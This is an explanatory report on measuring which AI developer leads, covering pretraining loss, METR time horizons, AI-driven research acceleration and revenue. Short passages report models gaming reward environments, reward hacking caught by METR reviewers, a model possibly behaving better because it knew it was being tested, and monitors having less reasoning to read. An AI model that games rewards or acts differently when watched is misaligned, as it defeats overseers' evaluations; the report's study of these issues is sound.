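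Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as evidence that the company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress came from later stages. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's lead by loss during those years would have concluded that the company was making no progress. Some of the flatness may be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it concedes that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

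### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposes using loss to set limits on AI development as well as to track progress. Developers would promise not to cross these "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

His case rests on the idea that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, progress in prediction should be an early sign of many kinds of new abilities, including ones for which nobody has written a test. Unlike benchmark scores, loss does not hit a ceiling, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may start to behave dangerously. Pachocki expects more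 transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Companies could therefore use a limit on loss to decide when to stop and examine a model, but they would not know which abilities to look for.

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, both because of what it misses and because companies could game it too easily. According to 机器之心, he gives several ways to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, such as changing how quickly the training software reduces its adjustments near the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Customers don't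 pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weaker on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores, and auditors could catch the lie.

Kaplan also worries that under a limit, developers who could not improve pretraining might put far more reinforcement learning into smaller models, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary.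 Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it knew it was being observed.

OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that the monitoring models will get stronger too. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

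Kaplan's objections matter more for judging leads than for pacing. A crude limit can still be useful for pacing, but a company that compared itself with a rival on loss alone could misjudge which of them was ahead, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show.

### The acceleration of 2026

Researchers at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's chart within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With other ways of fitting the trend, the later decline is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one.

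How soon OpenAI reaches the range that concerns Pachocki depends heavily on whether that pace lasts. Its unreleased model is at 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but would need almost a year and a half at the old one.

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers published on December 5. Models differ in how much their answers improve when they write more before finishing. This skill raises benchmark scores, because benchmarks let models write at length, and it can improve while loss stays flat. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this skill before 2026 and mainly through pretraining since, in which case the combined index would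 have risen steadily throughout. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation of why the loss fell. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up and will not continue. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. This account fits the long flat stretch in the chart. It would also make OpenAI's steep curve weak evidence that it is pulling away from Anthropic, whose loss kept falling while OpenAI's hardly moved.

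METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Going by the figures in Kaplan's chart, this seems to depend on which models one includes. Among released models, loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and by 0.013 in the next seven months, a slightly slower rate. If the endpoint is the unreleased November model instead, the drop over those seven months is 0.025, and the rate nearly doubles.

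### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

Companies withheld models from the public long before these charts were made. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. During that time, the public could not use OpenAI's strongest language model.

Claude Mythos Preview followed a different pattern in 2026. Anthropic has said that its staff used the model widely during the later stages of development, and in April it gave access to selected partners only. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic still published detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in hacking ability before the release. Anthropic also introduced its version of the ECI in its evaluations of the model, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A rival therefore knew roughly how far ahead Mythos Preview was, but could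 not use it or train on its outputs.

Fable 5 followed in June with the same loss as Mythos Preview, 0.250. If it came from the same pretrained model, the public waited about two months longer than the partners did. By November that wait was gone, as Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on the same day. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Restricted access now means fewer safeguards, and Anthropic has not named its stronger models.

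### Will companies keep their best research models?

A model that is good at AI research gives its owner a special reason not to sell it, since rivals could use it to catch up. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on circumstances.

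The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned limited computing power, because a company cannot run experiments on chips that are busy serving customers. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk of distillation. One researcher described a compromise in which a company never releases its largest model but sells cheaper models distilled from it.

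The main reason to expect labs to release their models instead was money, also cited in ten interviews. A startup founder said that people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because holding a model back is expensive and the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven researchers thought that governments might step in.

The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted had already published on the subject or been personally recommended. Still, events have supported parts of both views. In late 2026 Anthropic was selling a model that ranked first on public tests while its own staff had a better one. Financial pressure seems to keep the gap between internal and public models to months, and competition gives companies a reason not to close it.

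### What the law requires

Few laws cover models that a company uses but does not sell. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments to the state. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose or publish, and that there is no standard procedure for reporting on these deployments.

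Another gap is in which models count as frontier models. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that 机器之心 reported on.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on four aspects of the models they use internally: capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. A company would publish scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research with each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would also publish the share of its internal computing that goes to these models. More sensitive details would go to regulators or trusted auditors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even this limited reporting could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors long before a release, and that news of a large shift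 towards internal use might lead competitors to speed up their own.

### What a rival can know

Outside inspectors have seen more than the public has, but companies control what the inspectors can disclose. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A month later Anthropic released its loss curve, from which rivals can learn how much progress it has made but not what methods it used.

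In December 2026, OpenAI knew that Anthropic had a model 6.9 points better than Fable 5.2. Anthropic knew that OpenAI had a model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but didn't know how capable it was. Each company had chosen to publish its figure, and either figure could have been out of date within weeks.

This uncertainty can encourage a race even when the companies are level. Each sees its rival's public model, knows a better one probably exists, and may prepare for the worst case. Publishing internal scores would calm that fear if the companies turned out to be close, but would give the company behind a reason to hurry if its rival were far ahead. Disclosure probably does more good than harm among companies only a few months apart, but nobody has much evidence either way.

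Disclosure also determines whether companies can trust each other to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Amodei has also suggested that a company wait some days before using a newly trained model in capability research, while it tests the model's safety. Competitors could not tell from public releases whether a company had kept such a promise.

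A rival that watched only public scores could miss even a complete halt in training. If Anthropic had stopped all training in early December, it could still have released a model as good as its September one, and later one as good as its November one. Its public scores would have kept rising at about the usual pace until February or March, and the rival would have seen no reason to slow down.

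## Leading in agentic capability

An agent is an AI model with software that lets it run programs, edit files, look at the results and try again. Its agentic capability is the length and difficulty of the tasks it can finish by itself. A model that answers hard questions well can still be a poor agent, because one unnoticed mistake early in a long task can ruin hours of later work. AI research is also long work at a computer, so a developer whose agents do it well may improve faster than its rivals.

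### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave people and models the same 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some examples, with the time they took people:

- 3 seconds: pick the shell script out of four files
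- 9 minutes: find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation
- 56 minutes: write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples
- 8 hours: make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast

The people had about five years' experience on average, and METR used more than 2,500 hours of their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

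p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- *p* is the probability that the model succeeds.
- *t* is the task's length in human time.
- *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%.
- *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. It reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. With logarithms to base 2, those two points give a *β* of about 0.70, and the curve then predicts its success at any other length:

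- 4-minute task: 0.70 × log₂(59/4) = 2.7, and σ(2.7) = 94%
- 8-hour task: 0.70 × log₂(59/480) = −2.1, and σ(−2.1) = 11%

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much sooner than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being close to 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

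The human times come from people who were new to the task. In a test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable new hire two hours, and perhaps ten minutes for someone who knows the code. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They averaged 3.2 on a 16-point scale of messiness, which counts features such as unclear goals and the need to coordinate with others. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points.

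### Horizons in November 2026

METR's tasks became too short to measure the best models. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original study.

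At the newer pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* calculated the same rate from the January data. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. The November results show no slowdown yet.

The doubling time also converts a ratio of horizons into months:

lead in months = 3.6 × log₂(leader's horizon / rival's horizon)

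If one developer's best agent had a horizon of 27 hours and its rival's had 18, the lead would be 2.1 months. METR can barely detect a gap that small, because its estimate of each model's horizon has a wide margin of error. METR also doesn't test every model, and a test takes at least a week or two, so its results give a patchy ranking of developers.

The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The developers' order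 would stay the same, because the error would affect them all equally.

However, equal ratios may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The paper also notes that 29% of the tasks had no valid human time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate.

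Models are weaker at tasks where software can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and reinforcement learning works best. A lead in time horizon is mainly a lead in verifiable work, which includes much of AI engineering but less of choosing what to research.

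### Tools, effort and cost

A model's rank as an agent can differ from its overall rank. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first on the ECI in September, trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Gemini 4 Neon about matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, although it ranked lower overall.

Some of these differences come from the software around the model. Before a scored test, METR tries each model on separate practice tasks and chooses the tools that suit it, which may be Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It also checks that the model had enough tokens. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task, and correct the results when they find it. A company testing its own model with other tools or fewer tokens could get a different horizon.

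Spending matters even more inside the companies, where one researcher may run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Two developers with equally good models could therefore get very different amounts of research from them.

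### How a lead could compound

If agents speed up research, the developer with the best agents may build the next generation sooner, and its lead may grow by itself. A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose that a developer gains one point of capability a month at the start, and that its speed rises with its capability:

speed = 1 + k × C

- *speed* is in points per month.
- *C* is the developer's capability, counted from where its rival starts.
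- *k* is the strength of the feedback. At 0.05, each point gained adds 5% of the original speed.

Developer A starts two months ahead of rival R, meaning that A was at R's present level two months ago. With a *k* of 0.05, R's speed rises 1.8-fold in a year, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, described below.

| Assumptions | A's lead after a year, in points | A's lead after a year, in months |
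|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Equal feedback (*k* = 0.05) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Stronger equal feedback (*k* = 0.1) | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Equal feedback (0.05), but scarce compute limits both to 1.5 times their original speed | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A gets more from its agents (0.1) than R does (0.05) | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Equal feedback (0.05), and R copies from A | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal feedback (0.05), and R has 25% more compute | R leads by 2.1 | R leads by 0.8 |

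In the copying case, R gains an extra 0.1 points a month for every point it trails by. In the last case, 25% more compute makes R 25% faster.

Feedback alone widens the gap in points between the two companies' models on a given day, as the common intuition that the leader "runs away" suggests, but it leaves the lead at two months. R reaches each level two months after A did, and from then on its own agents help it as much as A's helped A. For the lead to grow in months, A must have some further advantage, such as better ways of using its agents or more chips to run them on. A large gap in points might help A gain one, if it can use two months with far better models to gain customers and data centres.

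Compute can widen or narrow the lead. When a shortage of chips for experiments limits both companies, their speeds and the gap in points stop rising. If both doubled their compute and became twice as fast, R would cover what had been a two-month gap in one month. With 25% more compute than A, R overtakes A after eight months whether the feedback is strong, weak or absent, because feedback multiplies R's advantage along with A's.

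If A halts all its research for a month while R continues with equal feedback, A loses one month of its lead, however strong the feedback is. Measured in points, the loss is larger when feedback is strong, because R improves more in that month. A developer that only postpones using a new model for research loses less, because it can keep using its older agents.

Real research progresses less smoothly than this model assumes, and *k* may change as agents take over whole projects or as good ideas get harder to find. We can still use the model to decide what to look for in the evidence: how strong the feedback is, whether bottlenecks are near, and whether one developer benefits more from the feedback than another.

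### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. METR's team did its work inside the company between August 12 and October 29, with a combined effort equal to that of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

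METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's private version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

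The result depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the results for public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the doubling is measurement error.

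AI may not be the only cause of faster progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw early signs of this happening.

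*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This finding matters most for the feedback model, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed details of bottlenecks and forecasts from the report, along with estimates of progress in algorithms and key intermediate measures. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it. The redacted evidence is therefore probably more informative than the published index scores, but still far from decisive.

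METR disclosed some limits on its independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

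Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its work was more modest than its private one. In August it told the public that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was above that. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

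The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected far less, forecasting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

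### How much help a researcher gets

METR has also run an experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, because the more eager users could not choose the stronger model. But the experiment was a pilot with only one task, which was easy to score.

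Surveys give higher numbers, such as the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that this figure, taken literally, would make AI as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

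The volume of code is easier to count but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in June that each engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, but said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued that eightfold code implies more than a doubling of a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. In the textbook Cobb–Douglas formula, for example, output is proportional to code volume raised to the power of coding's share in the work, so with a share of one third, eight times the code gives twice the output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

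Individual tasks can speed up far more than research as a whole. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast less than a year later. That is about a 17-fold increase in the speedup, but the pace at which Anthropic's models improved did not rise by anything close to that over the same period. Faster code saves time and chips, but people still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results.

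### What the three companies report

In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated it. The rise is too steep to be only a quirk of the ratings, but the percentages depend on what counts as leading in those ratings.

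OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For the September edition, OpenAI had an AI agent classify each attempt and excluded those with unclear outcomes. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also reported that its agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday, based on how long they ran rather than what they achieved.

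These results look weak beside METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two kinds of measurement at 80% success and found that METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do. However, he estimated the METR-style horizons from ECI scores, and part of the gap may come from differences in whose working times were used. If the times in OpenAI's data are those of its own researchers, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same work, which would turn a task of two to four hours into one of 10 to 72 hours. That could account for the gap at 50% success, but only some of a 33-fold gap at 80%. The untidiness of real work probably explains much of the rest.

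Google DeepMind reported the least effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), it found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

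A month later, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant the models that followed Argon, or he may have used the term loosely for any help from AI. The October finding rests on a measured trend rather than an executive's impression, so it deserves more weight for the period it covers, but it can't establish what happened in November.

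### Three numbers that do not make a ranking

At DeepMind, 88% of code changes needed a person. The remaining 12% cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of research work of all kinds. Anthropic can also count Claude as leading work that DeepMind would record as needing a person, because a person supervised it. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that its researchers chose to delegate. If they delegated harder tasks, that rate could fall even as the agents contributed more.

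Estimates of acceleration are also hard to compare across developers, because each measures a company against its own past. Suppose one developer doubles its pace from 10 points a year to 20, while another gains a steady 25. Only the first would report a speed-up, but the second would still be improving faster. Anthropic's doubling and DeepMind's steady trend therefore do not show that Anthropic is faster or has stronger feedback. They are only weak evidence for the one case in which feedback makes a two-month lead grow, measured in months.

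An outside group could compare companies by repeating METR's experiment at each one, with the same task, similar participants and the company's best internal agents. METR's pilot compared two Claude models, so it measured how much Anthropic's agents had improved, not how far ahead they were of other companies' agents.

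## Leading in deployment and revenue

In late 2026, OpenAI had the most popular chatbot and Anthropic had the highest revenue, so either could claim to lead the market. A developer can base that claim on its number of users, how much they use its products, its share of business spending, or its total revenue.

### Users, volume, spending and revenue

| Measure | What one counts | Who led in late 2026 |
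|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use a product in a given week or month | OpenAI |
| Volume | Tokens that a developer's models process | Unclear |
| Business spending | What companies pay for models and AI tools | Anthropic, at least for direct access to models |
| Revenue | Sales to businesses and consumers together | Anthropic |

In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month, so the gap in weekly users was wider than 150 million. ChatGPT still dominated the consumer market in December 2026, though by a shrinking margin, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

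Anthropic reaches fewer people and earns most of its money from large customers. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, about 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers paid the rest. The average large customer paid about $2.2 million, and the average small one paid about $230.

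Volume can differ from revenue because prices vary so much. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*, Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July 2026 while selling fewer tokens at higher prices. Open-weight models are the opposite case, with a larger share of tokens than of spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, and 岳 (2026) summarizes its main results in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Open-weight models' share of the tokens that companies used rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. They cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, against 70 cents for closed models, so 19% of the tokens accounts for only about 4% of the spending. Chinese developers' models received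 89% of the open-weight spending, which is less than 4% of all spending on models. A Chinese developer can therefore become important to American businesses while taking very little revenue from American rivals.

Menlo also estimated how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a company's own software calls a model. Anthropic's share rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. But business spending on AI rose more than fivefold, from $33 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $176.8 billion in September 2026. If API spending kept pace, Google's API sales more than doubled despite its smaller share. Pejic adds that Google sells much of its AI to businesses as part of its office software and cloud services, which API figures leave out.

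Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on another survey, in which 162 companies named their main platform for running AI agents in August. A third chose OpenAI's, 24% chose Google's and 11% chose Anthropic's. The sample is small, and the two surveys need not conflict, because a company can build on one developer's agent software and buy most of its tokens from another.

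### Run-rate and reported revenue

Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters column on how Anthropic scales its recent sales up to a yearly run rate:

run-rate revenue = 13 × U + 12 × S

- *U* is sales over the last 28 days to customers who pay according to use.
- *S* is a month's income from subscriptions.

A company with $5 billion in usage sales and $1.3 billion in subscriptions would have a run rate of ($5 billion × 13) + ($1.3 billion × 12), or about $81 billion. This split is invented, but the total matches the run rate Anthropic reported for October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

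Anthropic's revenue over the past year was much lower than its run rate because the company had grown so fast. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an account of the company's amended filing for its stock-market listing, that third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, but revenue for the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion. A run rate equals next year's revenue only if sales stay level, and customers who pay by use can cut back at any time.

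OpenAI also adds subscription income to a projection of usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, but it has not published a formula. Press reports in the autumn of 2026 put its run rate anywhere from $40 billion to $70 billion:

| Figure | Date it refers to | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Over $40 billion | Mid-August | Included sales through Microsoft's cloud for which OpenAI no longer received revenue |
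| Nearly $70 billion | End of September | An estimate that circulated among investors |
| Nearly $50 billion | End of September | What OpenAI told investors |
| $70 billion or more | End of December | OpenAI's forecast |
| About $50 billion | End of November | A press report based on unnamed sources |

Much of the confusion comes from sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 for a model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods comply with American accounting rules, and that the $70 billion figure for September was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic does. Mills had reported that figure nine days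 earlier in *Scoop* (2026).

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reports another account, in which a single investor made the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief said that the run rate had grown 70% over the quarter. Increasing the $40 billion reported for August by 70% gives $68 billion, so the investor may have applied the growth rate to the wrong starting point. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still described OpenAI's revenue as heading towards about $70 billion, compared with Anthropic's $81 billion.

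The lower September figure fits OpenAI's reported sales. If the run rate rose 70% over the quarter to $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which would produce about $10 billion of revenue in three months. Pejic also puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion.

Anthropic leads on all of these figures, but by very different amounts. Its third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's, and its October run rate was about 60% higher than OpenAI's $50 billion. The run-rate lead shrinks to about 16% using the $70 billion estimate for OpenAI, which is meant to count both companies' sales in the same way.

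### From revenue to compute

Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because one counts as income and the other as a cost. Fortune (2026) repeated the remark in June, when Anthropic's revenue run rate had just reached $47 billion. By November the company had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing.

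A developer short of chips can use its revenue to get more compute quickly, but at a higher price. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it took in more than two dollars, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Demand then exceeded the capacity it had reserved, so in the third quarter it rented $5 billion of compute on short contracts, at much higher prices than under its long ones. This was the main reason it swung from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million.

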